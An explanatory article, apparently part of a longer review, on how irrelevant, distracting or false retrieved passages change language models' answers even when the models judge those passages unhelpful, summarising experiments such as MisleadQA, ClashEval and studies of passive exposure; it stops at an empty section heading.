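# Language models that recognise irrelevant passages and still follow them

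## What it means to recognise a passage and to follow it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model whose prompt includes passages fetched by a search component. Without those passages, the model can state only what it learned in training. This parametric knowledge stops at the date when training ended and doesn't cover private files. Search supplies the missing information, but it also brings in a lot of useless text. In experiments, such text can change a model's answer even when the same model, asked directly, labels the text as unhelpful. To measure that mismatch, researchers have to separate a model's judgement of a passage from the passage's effect on its answer. They also have to decide when following a passage counts as a mistake.

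### How a passage reaches the answer

As Tang, Li and colleagues describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), the system cuts its documents into passages and indexes them before any question arrives. The search component then scores the passages against each question and returns the best. Older scoring methods match words. Most current systems turn the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and score the pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A slower, more thorough model may then rerank the top passages. The system puts the best ones into the prompt with an instruction and the question, and the language model writes its answer.

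In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure over about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. They instructed the model to extract a short answer from the documents, or to output a fixed refusal if none contained one.

The search score measures how much a passage resembles the question, not whether it answers the question. A system set to return five passages returns five even if the index holds no answer, so the language model has to work out which ones are relevant. In newer "agentic" systems the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, but as Tang and colleagues point out, the stages stay the same, and the retrieved text still has to reach the model, usually through the prompt.

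Some of the evidence comes from inside the model, and following it requires four terms. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the first three. A hidden state is the vector that represents the text so far at a given layer. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier positions to later ones. A logit is the model's raw score for a candidate next token (a word or piece of a word), before a final step turns the scores into probabilities. A probe, the subject of *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is a simple separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a passage's relevance, from hidden states.

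### Kinds of passage

We can ask a model "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with or without a passage in the prompt. Without one, it will probably answer 12 February 1809, which is its closed-book answer.

A gold passage contains or directly supports the correct answer, such as a biography that gives the date. (Cuconasu and colleagues reserve "gold" for the one passage that their dataset pairs with the question, and call any other passage with the answer "relevant".) Every other passage is unhelpful, though in different ways. A random passage is on a different subject, such as the migration of eels. A distracting passage is on the question's subject but does not answer it. For the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born on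 August 1, 1843. The sentence has the right surname and verb, and a date where the answer would be. A false passage addresses the question but states a wrong answer, such as that Abraham Lincoln was born on 4 March 1811. If a model has learned the true date, the false passage creates a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between a passage and parametric knowledge, or between two passages.

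The line between distracting and false passages is not sharp. Amiraz and colleagues also count a passage as distracting if it mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it ("it is a common misconception that..."), hedges a wrong answer with "may have", or describes a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different. None of these passages asserts anything false about the question, so a model that takes the wrong answer from one has misread it.

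### Recognition, steering and the gap between them

Recognition is the model's ability to tell helpful passages from unhelpful ones. It can show in what the model says when asked whether a passage helps, in abstention (declining to answer because the passages do not support an answer), or in the hidden states, where a probe may detect it. These signs need not agree. Steering is the change that a passage makes to the model's answer. Measuring it only requires comparing the model's answers with and without the passage, not asking the model to assess the passage.

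It is easy to conflate recognising a passage with following it. Amiraz and colleagues instruct the model to abstain if the passage doesn't contain an answer, and define a passage's distracting effect as one minus the probability that the model abstains. This measure takes little compute and works well for ranking passages, which is how they use it. But if a model ignores the instruction and answers "12 February 1809" from its own knowledge, the passage gets a high distraction score even though it didn't change the answer. They acknowledge this problem and argue that it affects all passages for the same question about equally.

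The recognition–steering gap is steering by passages that the same model recognises as unhelpful. As a formula:

gap = P(answer switches | model judges the passage unhelpful) − P(answer switches | resampling or neutral text)

The second term is there because answers also change for unrelated reasons. Many systems choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can yield different answers on two runs, and almost any edit to a prompt changes a few answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence in each question, the answer changed on 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was too small to tell from chance. Without this comparison, the first result would have looked like gender bias.

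The measured effect of a passage depends on which baseline is subtracted. Resampling, which means running the same prompt again, removes only the randomness. Neutral text also removes the effect of adding any text at all, which leaves the effect of the passage's content. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) show in *The Illusion of Robustness* that the two baselines are not interchangeable. They put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions, estimated the sampling noise from repeated runs without the pseudo-words, subtracted it, and still found a shift. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. On one of them, however, the chance of answering a given question correctly rose or fell by an average of 4.9 points, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Comparing only average accuracy with and without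 passages can therefore miss most of the changes in individual answers.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions correctly closed-book. A researcher then pairs each question with an unhelpful passage, asks the model to label the passage, and separately asks the question again with the passage in the prompt.

| Model's label for the passage | Passages | Answers that switch | Switch rate |
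|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Helpful | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

Recognition is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Overall steering is 25%. The switch rate despite recognition is 180 out of 900, or 20%. If asking the same questions again with no passage changes 3% of the answers, the gap is 20 − 3 = 17 percentage points. Strictly, the 3% should come from the same 900 questions, because a model is more likely to switch when its answer was already unstable. Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation of that kind.

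In this example, 180 of the 250 switches are in the first row, where the model had labelled the passages correctly. If it had labelled the other hundred correctly too, and had switched on those at the same 20% rate, the total would have fallen only to 200. Better detection of useless passages alone would therefore have removed a fifth of the switches.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, draw a similar line with two terms from cognitive science: monitoring, which is noticing a problem, and control, which is adjusting behaviour to it. Their statistic is different, though. They take the rate of dangerous recommendations among responses that acknowledge a contradiction in the documents, and subtract the rate among responses that do not. The same kind of subtraction on the invented table gives 20 − 70 = −50 points, so recognition goes along with far less switching.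 Both results hold at once. A model can do much better on the passages it recognises and still have 17 points of steering that recognition did not prevent. (Nor does the −50 prove that recognition did the protecting. The hundred passages that fooled the labeller may simply have been the more misleading ones.)

### Irrelevant is not the same as false

Suppose a passage wrongly gives Lincoln's date of birth as 4 March 1811, and a model correctly judges it relevant to a question about the year he was born. If the model then answers 1811, its answer is consistent with its judgement of relevance. The error is a failure to identify the passage as false, so it should not count as "recognised but followed". It would count only if the model had judged the passage incorrect or otherwise unhelpful and still answered 1811. The wording of the recognition question therefore matters a lot, because "Is this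 on topic?", "Does this contain an answer?" and "Is this true?" can get different answers for the same passage.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports on 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the wrong name planted in the passage, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and only 4.3% were right. The paper links this to a 2024 finding by Wan and colleagues that models select evidence by relevance rather than credibility. On that account, the models judge relevance tolerably well but hardly judge credibility at all.

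The 36.2% also shows why following is narrower than steering. A model follows a passage when it gives the answer the passage states. A passage can also steer a model from a correct answer to one that appears nowhere in the text. A random passage can do harm only in this second way, because it states no answer to the question.

### When a model ought to follow a passage

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) describe an ideal question answering system in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*. If a relevant passage contradicts the system's parametric knowledge, the system should change its answer to match the passage. If the passage is irrelevant, the system should give the same answer it would have given without it, even if that answer is wrong.

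Applying the first rule to facts that change is the purpose of retrieval, even though the rule sounds perverse for a fixed fact like Lincoln's birthday. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, gives small models a passage written after the reform, and they then answer 71–98% of the items correctly. A model that relied on its parametric knowledge here would answer incorrectly.

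But the passage, rather than the model's knowledge, may be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official guidance and rules, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine on deference to federal agencies. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, as they should. But even without an instruction to trust the document, outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. As in the invented example above, these percentages cover only questions that the model had answered correctly without a document.

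For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and the question fixed and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that a model should follow the document on one date and ignore it on the other. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had lapsed, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 pairs, which suggests that the larger models can apply a rule about validity if the prompt states it.

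The correct answer also depends on what the user asked for. A lawyer checking a contract wants to know what it says, even if it is mistaken. Models can follow such requests because of instruction tuning, which further trains a base model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote three instructions that differ only in which source the model should prefer. "Context-Exclusive" tells the model to use relevant information from the passages even if it is incorrect, and to say "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. "Context-First" is the same except that the model falls back on its own knowledge when the passages are irrelevant. "Memory-First" tells the model to use its own knowledge if it is certain, and the passages otherwise. For a model that is sure of Lincoln's date,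 the correct answers are as follows.

| Instruction | Gold passage (1809) | False passage (1811) | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Exclusive | 1809 | 1811 | "I don't know" |
| Context-First | 1809 | 1811 | 1809 |
| Memory-First | 1809 | 1809 | 1809 |

Wu and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models on three question sets. Each prompt contained between one and a thousand passages, at most one of them relevant. Their strictest score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly under every instruction and with every kind of context. No model reached 50% on this score, and the smaller Llama came close to zero in some cases. The score is better evidence of inconsistency than of failure on any one kind of prompt, because a model that was right 92% of the time in each of the nine combinations of instruction and context, independently, would score only 47%.

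When the prompt contained a false passage, switching from the two instructions that allow memory to the one that forbids it, Context-Exclusive, lowered the Llama models' accuracy by up to 10.2 points and raised the Qwen models' accuracy by nearly 20. The strict instruction also led models to decline questions they could otherwise answer. Wu and colleagues sampled questions where a gold passage was present and a model failed under Context-Exclusive but succeeded under the other instructions. For Qwen2.5-72B, at least 95% of those failures were "I don't know" responses.

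When the instructions allowed models to use memory, irrelevant passages often led them to answer "no", "none" or "0" to questions whose underlying facts they had learned. Asked whether plants make their food by photosynthesis or "moonthesis", a model with one passage in the prompt answered "No". With a thousand passages, it answered photosynthesis and explained its answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that models rely more on memory as the prompt gets longer. The required format, a bare number, yes/no or name, may also contribute to the error, since the model dropped that format when it gave the correct answer.

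The models discussed so far date from 2024. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests five newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on single sentences that contradict what the models had learned. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt, they gave the document's answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Telling them to use their own knowledge therefore had some effect on every model, but at least one mostly disregarded it. With neither instruction, GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence 98.4% of the time, which is hard to call an error because the prompt didn't specify which source to prefer.

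The cleanest test of the gap combines a question that the model answers correctly closed-book, a random or distracting passage, and an instruction that lets the model answer from memory. Keeping 12 February 1809 is then right under Shaier and colleagues' rules and under both of Wu and colleagues' instructions that allow memory. Under a documents-only instruction, the right answer is "I don't know" when the passage is the sentence about Robert Todd Lincoln. A model that switches from 1809 to that answer is following the instruction, so researchers have to count such abstentions separately from wrong answers. Switching to August 1, 1843 is wrong under all three instructions.

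## Experiments that compare answers with and without an unhelpful passage

To measure how much an unhelpful passage steers a model, researchers ask the same question with and without the passage, keeping the instruction and any answer options fixed, and count how often the answer changes. This count does not measure whether the model recognised the passage as irrelevant.

Many of these experiments count only questions that the model answers correctly closed-book, without any passage. Any change in correctness is then a loss, which makes the harm easy to measure. However, this restriction excludes questions where a passage happened to help. It also includes lucky guesses, which may change more easily than answers based on facts the model has learned.

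### From arithmetic to altered facts

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created variants of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. One problem asks how much Maria spends on soap in a year if she buys $8 bars that each last two months. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. Under one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months and answered $960. Under another, it did not use the ten-month figure but left out the fact that each bar lasts two months, and answered $96. The added sentence steered both answers, though only the first used information from it.

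With a prompt that demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the 72.4% to 77.8%. Added sentences on the problem's own topic lowered accuracy more (63.1% solved) than sentences on another topic (80.7%). Shi and colleagues also counted how many problems the model solved under every added sentence. With the best of the basic prompting methods, it was 18%. This low figure partly reflects the number of versions of each problem, about 40. A model that solved each version 98% of the time, independently, would solve all 40 for only 45% of the problems.

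*How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) pairs factual questions with unhelpful text that a search component might return. One question asks in which city the basketball player Julius Erving was born. The unrelated text describes another man's house in Baltimore, while the related text recalls a memorable game that Erving played there. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to a wrong answer in 5.5% of cases with unrelated text of this kind and 22.5% of cases with related text.

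In the same results, related text misled GPT-3.5 Turbo more often than unrelated text did, but it changed fewer answers overall if we also count switches to the option "I'm not sure". With unrelated text, the model chose that option 72.3% of the time and kept only about 22% of its answers. With related text, it chose that option 28.3% of the time and kept about 49% of its answers.

Wu, Xie and colleagues also tested the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, this time on a mixture of five irrelevant texts and two relevant ones. It lowered the misled rate only slightly, from 6.1% to 5.7%. Telling the model to think step by step raised the rate to 10.1%. With three irrelevant texts and one relevant one, GPT-3.5 Turbo was misled more often on multiple-choice questions (5.5%) than when it had to write its own answer (2.7%).

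*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models with false passages. It collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a text containing the answer, and altered that answer by varying amounts. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". When the model was right without the text and the text was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the text's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When the model was wrong and the text was right, both adopted the text's answer about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus's lower rate with false texts was not simply due to a general tendency to keep its own answer.

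Models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth, and less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. *ClashEval* uses the second pattern to choose between the model's answers with and without the text, keeping the one whose confidence ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also rejected correct texts about four times as often.

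These early studies used different questions, models and kinds of text, so we can't compare their percentages to determine whether a false passage steers a model more than a distracting one. Amiraz and colleagues, whose distracting-effect score belongs with the abstention tests, had placed distracting passages beside gold ones but had not tested matching false passages. Yoran and colleagues had shown in 2024 that irrelevant passages harm the performance of retrieval-augmented models unless the models are trained to handle them. Later experiments matched the passages more closely, used text that gives no reason to change an answer, and tracked individual questions instead of averages.

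### True passages about the wrong thing, and false ones

For *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote three passages for each of 959 multiple-choice questions. One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. The gold passage gives that figure, and the false passage gives $5.15 for the same date. The third, a distracting passage, correctly gives $5.15 for 1 January 1998. Wang and colleagues call this kind of distracting passage out-of-scope, meaning that it is true of a different time, place or entity from the one in the question. The false and distracting passages point to the same wrong option, and every question also includes "Insufficient information" as an option.

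Six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters and no thinking mode, answered the questions first without passages (closed-book) and then with them. The models always gave their most probable option, so random variation between runs does not affect the results. The table shows what happened to the answers each model got right closed-book, averaged over the six models. "With gold" averages the two possible orders of the passages. The rows marked "applicable only" come from a second run with a stricter instruction.

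| Passages in the prompt | Instruction | Correct | Planted wrong answer | Abstains | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | None | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Out-of-scope | Applicable only | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% | 0.1% |
| False | None | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| False | Applicable only | 13.9% | 69.4% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-scope with gold | None | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
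| Out-of-scope with gold | Applicable only | 93.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| False with gold | None | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| False with gold | Applicable only | 42.3% | 12.6% | 44.5% | 0.7% |

The out-of-scope passage moved models to the planted answer in 29.3% of cases, and the false passage did so in 75.4%. OLMo-2-13B raised the first figure by taking the planted answer 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. If we also count abstentions and other wrong options, the out-of-scope passage changed 43% of correct answers and the false passage changed 82%.

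Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the first effect. The wages given for 1997 and 1998 can both be true, but only one of them answers the question. The false passage contradicts the gold passage about the same date, so the model has to use what it already knows to choose between them. It had answered correctly closed-book, and the gold passage supported that answer, yet it still chose the planted answer in 21.0% of cases. The rate was 3.9% when the gold passage came first and 38.1% when the false passage came first. Both passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the one nearer to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being nearer.

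The 29.3% probably overstates how often a passage overrode something the model knew. Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options on a sample of 200 questions, and only 62% of the answers that were correct without a passage stayed correct in all three orders. When the answer had stayed correct, the out-of-scope passage misled models 17.6% of the time and the false passage 57.9%, compared with 27.7% and 71.1% for the whole sample in the original order.

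The breakdown by type of question suggests the same thing. On one set of questions about places, the models answered 72–85% correctly closed-book, and the out-of-scope passage then misled them on 7.6% of those. Another set concerned entities that share a name, such as two townships in Ohio both called Adams. The models answered only 22–38% of these correctly closed-book, and the passage misled them on 73.6% of those. Blind guessing among the four substantive options would give 25%, so many of the correct answers were presumably guesses. The two sets differ in other ways, but a model that had guessed a township's population would be unlikely to keep its guess when the passage gave a different figure.

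### Why the stricter instruction mostly produces abstentions

The "applicable only" instruction tells the model to use only evidence about the exact entity, time and conditions in the question. The model must not use outside knowledge to correct that evidence, and must choose "Insufficient information" if applicable evidence is missing or conflicting.

When the model is given only an out-of-scope passage, abstention is the only response that complies with these rules, because the passage doesn't apply and the model may not use its memory. The planted answer therefore became about half as common, a drop of 14 points, but correct answers fell by 50 points, from 56.8% to 7.0%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues' "Context-Exclusive" instruction, which also forbids the use of memory, caused a similar loss of correct answers.

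When the model sees only a false passage, the rules require the wrong answer, because the passage applies to the question and the model is not allowed to correct it. When a false passage appears beside a gold one, the rules require the model to abstain. On average, the models did so in fewer than half of cases, but Gemma-3-12B abstained 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-32B 7.2%.

The instruction lowered accuracy over all 959 questions from 98.7% to 91.3% even when the prompt contained only the gold passage. The instruction changes several things at once, so this experiment can't show which change caused the drop. Wang and colleagues did not test a version that lets the model use its memory when a passage doesn't apply, which a builder who wants correct answers would probably ask for.

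### Passages that offer no answer at all

Every misleading passage in *MisleadQA* contains a candidate answer. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) instead studied text that should not settle the task. They placed a passage in a message before the task, without asking the model to agree with or use it, and called this passive exposure. Five open-weight models did four types of task. Three closed-weight models did only the first type, with reasoning switched off.

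The first type is a choice between a more and a less cautious action. For example, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets or use it for all eighty. The passage is an invented insurer's bulletin about workshops and factories. In one version, new procedures failed after a promising start, and in the other they kept working. After the report of failures, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious action 0.5% of the time, down from 50.5% with no passage. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 40.1 points towards caution after reports of failure and 42.0 points away from it after reports of success. Across all eight models, the average shifts were 24.6 points towards caution and 25.3 points away from it.

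These choices have no correct answer, and the bulletin has a little value as evidence. A manager who had just read about procedures failing late might sensibly try ten sets first. The size of the shift is harder to defend, because the bulletin includes a warning that its records concern unrelated processes and are not recommendations for any particular workplace.

The second type used real Reddit comments, placed before fifteen choices about housing, energy and working arrangements. Replacing a comment with one that took the opposite side moved the models' choices by 55.5 points for housing, 39.9 for energy and 27.8 for work. Zheng and colleagues also tried neutral comments. Those about working arrangements raised the preference for remote work by an estimated 7.9 points. Measured against that baseline, neither opinion about work had an effect distinguishable from zero. The direct difference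 between the two opinions doesn't depend on the baseline.

Each task of the third type has one correct answer. The model must pick the cheapest product that meets every requirement, and the prompt lists all the specifications. In one task, the shopper needs a charger that supplies at least 65 watts. Charger A supplies 65 watts and costs A$49, and charger B supplies 60 watts and costs A$44, so A is the only correct choice. The added text is three reviews that praise B's packaging, printed labels and polite customer service.

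Without reviews, the models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. Reviews that praised its packaging raised this by 19.2 points, and reviews that criticised the packaging raised it by 17.1 points. The shopper's rule leaves no room for packaging, so the effect can't be a matter of taste. Mentioning a product did not always help it, however. Praise for the correct product made almost no difference to the choice, and criticism of it raised the wrong product's probability by 2.4 points. The product tasks had no neutral text as a control, so some of these changes may come from the added text alone.

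In the fourth type, models accepted or rejected nine false claims about wind energy after reading passages on other subjects. One passage, about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent oil changes, came before the claim that turbine gearboxes need an oil change every 500 hours. Acceptance of false claims rose from 13.7% to 28.2%. Acceptance of nine true statements stayed at about 89%, although it had little room to rise. This is weaker evidence of error than the product task, because although sawmill gearboxes are poor evidence about wind turbines, the passage does suggest an analogy, and a model that is unsure might give it some weight.

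### Reminders and reasoning

On the caution tasks, Zheng and colleagues tested whether adding "When using external information, evaluate it critically" to the prompt would reduce the effect of the bad reports. Averaged over the five open-weight models, that effect shrank by 37%, from 14.1 to 8.9 points. The effect of the good reports grew slightly.

Even the 37% reduction in the difference came mainly from the reminder making the models more cautious when they had no passage to evaluate. Without the reminder, the models chose the less cautious action 42.7% of the time with no passage and 28.6% after a bad report. With it, the figures were 34.2% and 25.4%. A builder who looked only at the difference could mistake this for better use of evidence. On the Reddit tasks, a reminder to remain objective reduced the distance between opposing opinions by only 15–20%.

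Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, did not help either. The effect of good reports on the caution tasks grew from 31.3 to 54.8 points. The effect of bad reports rose from 24.4 to 30.2 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

The written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. Zheng and colleagues read 48 traces. The model used the passage to support its recommendation in all of them, and in 25 it first stated some limit on the evidence. In one of these, the model had to decide whether a caption sheet needed a second proofread. It noted that the passage suggested a correlation and set no strict rule, then relied on that correlation to recommend publishing after one proofread. In another trace, the model asserted, with no support from the prompt, that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the anonymous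 organisations in the passage.

In each of these 25 traces, the model expresses a reservation about the passage and relies on it in the same response, which is closer to the recognition–steering gap than a change of answer alone. But calling evidence limited is milder than calling it unhelpful, and readers can give limited evidence a little weight without contradicting themselves. The traces were also a fixed set that the researchers had already inspected, not a random sample. Written reasoning may not reveal what caused an answer, and in one case the reasoning recommended one option but the final answer was the other.

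Zheng and colleagues also delivered the passages as tool output, as an agent would receive them. Four of the five open-weight models still shifted in the expected directions. The fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, became less cautious after bad reports. Marking text as external therefore doesn't reliably stop it from affecting a decision.

### Why average accuracy understates steering

The pseudo-word experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which gains and losses cancelled out in the overall accuracy, rest on two different averages. For question *i*, let

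Δᵢ = P(correct with added text) − P(correct without it)

where the first probability is averaged over ten different added texts. The change in accuracy is the mean of Δᵢ over all questions. Zhang and colleagues' measure of instability is the mean of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the sign, so that a gain on one question can't offset a loss on another. They also report the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Picking out the worst tenth would turn up some losses by luck alone, so they subtract the sampling noise from this figure too.

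On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the pseudo-words lowered Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy by 3.0 points. Its scores on individual questions changed by an average of 11.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's overall accuracy on the same questions rose by 8.5 points, while its scores on individual questions changed by an average of 13.6 points.

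Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause some instability, as were random web pages and transcripts of other questions and answers. The affected questions differed from model to model, and on the MMLU-Pro benchmark the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. Developers therefore can't use a list of one model's fragile questions to predict another's. Instruction-tuned models were no more stable. Adding pseudo-words moved the average question by 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and by 6.3 points in the further-trained version.

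Even this measure misses some of the passage's influence, because it tracks only whether an answer is correct. A switch from one wrong answer to another counts as no change. Experiments limited to questions the model answers correctly without the passage record only losses, whereas average accuracy combines losses and gains. A full count would compare the answers themselves, right or wrong, with those from repeated runs without the passage.

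Reasoning helped in these experiments, unlike in those with Qwen3-32B. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. With GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting sharply reduced the effect, though some questions still showed large losses at the highest setting. The results probably differ because reasoning lets a model check its work but also build an argument from whatever the passage contains. Many of the errors that pseudo-words introduced on MMLU-Pro were calculation slips, which checking can catch, and pseudo-words contain nothing to argue from. The insurer's bulletin and the text about Julius Erving do contain material for an argument, and step-by-step prompting also made results worse with the Erving text.

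### What a changed answer leaves open

Switching to a wrong answer can be reasonable. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right and the passage's answer 10%, and that such passages are right nine times in ten and otherwise equally likely to give any of four wrong answers. The passage then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.9 ÷ 0.025 = 36. The odds move from 1:6 to 6:1, so the model should switch. If it had instead given its own answer 99% and the passage's answer 0.25%, the odds would move only from 1:396 to 1:11, and it should keep its answer. *ClashEval* found that models keep their answers more often when they are more confident, which is the direction this calculation predicts.

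A true passage about the wrong year can still be evidence. Minimum wages often stay the same from one year to the next, so someone who doesn't know Nebraska's wage for 1997 could reasonably guess the 1998 figure. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the two figures differ, so this guess is always wrong in their data.

Some of the experiments exclude this explanation, because they use pseudo-words, which are not evidence for anything, or a review of packaging, which has no bearing on a rule about watts and price. But a model that switches its answer in those experiments may have failed to recognise that the text was useless, or it may have recognised this and switched anyway. Researchers need a separate measure of recognition to distinguish the two.

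For 200 of their questions, Wang and colleagues asked each model, in a separate request, whether the out-of-scope passage applied to the time, place and entity in the question. The models correctly answered no in 62.4% of cases. On questions they had answered correctly without a passage, the models switched to the planted answer 66.1% of the time when they had judged the passage applicable and 20.3% when they had judged it inapplicable. The counts for the six models add up to 154 switches. In 76 of these, the same model had judged the passage inapplicable. OLMo-2-13B accounts for 38 of those 76, but every model made at least four. Because the judgement and the answer came from separate requests, a model that could spot the mismatch when asked may still have missed it while answering.

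## Experiments that question the model about its passages and then watch its answer

Like *MisleadQA*, *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) tested a model's judgement and its answers separately. Wang, Feng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50 words about each of 9,083 subjects. They then changed a name, date or place in each paragraph, or swapped in another subject's name, so that it contradicted what the model had written.

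The model was shown either the original or the altered paragraph and asked whether it conflicted with what the model knew. When the model said yes, it was almost always right, but it said yes to only 14.4% of the altered paragraphs. Step-by-step reasoning raised that share to 63.9%. A longer procedure, which checks the paragraph sentence by sentence, raised it to 72.8% but produced more false alarms.

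Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that models are good at noticing conflicts, which overstates the result for the plain yes/no question. If original and altered paragraphs were equally common, the model would answer that question correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure is about 82%, which fits the conclusion better.

The model did worse at handling the conflict. Given an altered paragraph and a question about the altered detail, it had to give two answers, one from the paragraph and one from its own knowledge. It got both right in only 3.1% of cases, mostly because it gave a single answer. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 28.5%, so the model had probably failed partly because it misread the task. The best prompt reached 56.9%.

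These are separate averages for noticing and handling. They don't show whether the model mishandled the same conflicts that it had noticed.

### Documents that pile up over four turns

Yu and colleagues distinguish monitoring from control. They followed single conversations from the point where the model acknowledges a contradiction to its final advice, using six scenarios on subjects such as supplements, software security and retirement savings. In one, the user asks about the benefits of vitamin D (turn 0) and then whether high doses are safe without medical supervision (turn 1). At turn 2, the user says that some sources call high doses safe while others warn of kidney damage, and asks which are correct. At turn 3, the user, a healthy 45-year-old, asks what daily dose to take.

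At each turn, the search component adds five documents to those it fetched earlier, and the prompt holds up to twelve. Yu and colleagues put a misleading sentence at the start of 30% of the documents in the collection, such as a claim that the World Health Organization has confirmed complete safety. Six schedules determine on which turns the search can return these altered documents.

A reply at turn 2 counts as acknowledging the contradiction if it contains a word from a list that includes "however". A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rates how dangerous each reply is. Two human annotators rated a much smaller sample.

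| Model | Acknowledges contradiction, turn 2 | Same, not counting "however" | Dangerous advice, turn 3 (automatic judge) | Dangerous advice, turn 3 (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% | 11% |

By the automatic judge's ratings, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictions most often and also gave dangerous advice most often, while Mistral-7B did both least often. This comparison is weak evidence by itself because the models differ in many ways, so Yu and colleagues also compared 216 conversations within each model. In all four models, the danger rates for replies that did and didn't acknowledge the contradiction were within 10 points of each other, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A further test ruled out differences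 of more than 15 points.

In larger Qwen2.5 models, the automatic danger rate rose from 67% to 87% at 14 billion parameters and 94% at 32 billion, while acknowledgement stayed between 43% and 51% across all four sizes. At the two larger sizes, conversations with an acknowledgement ended in dangerous advice more often than those without one.

Prompts that encouraged models to look for contradictions raised acknowledgement but didn't reliably lower the danger rate. When the prompt told models to express uncertainty about contradictory evidence, Qwen2.5-7B's acknowledgement rose from 51% to 87% and its danger rate fell from 67% to 35%. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B's acknowledgement rose from 24% to 92%, but its danger rate also rose, from 39% to 47%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen's acknowledgement rose from 43% to 92%, while its danger rate only fell from 94% to 87%. When a prompt made models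 list and weigh the contradictions first, Mistral-7B's acknowledgement rose from 12% to 97% and its danger rate from 18% to 57%.

### How much of this survives human checking

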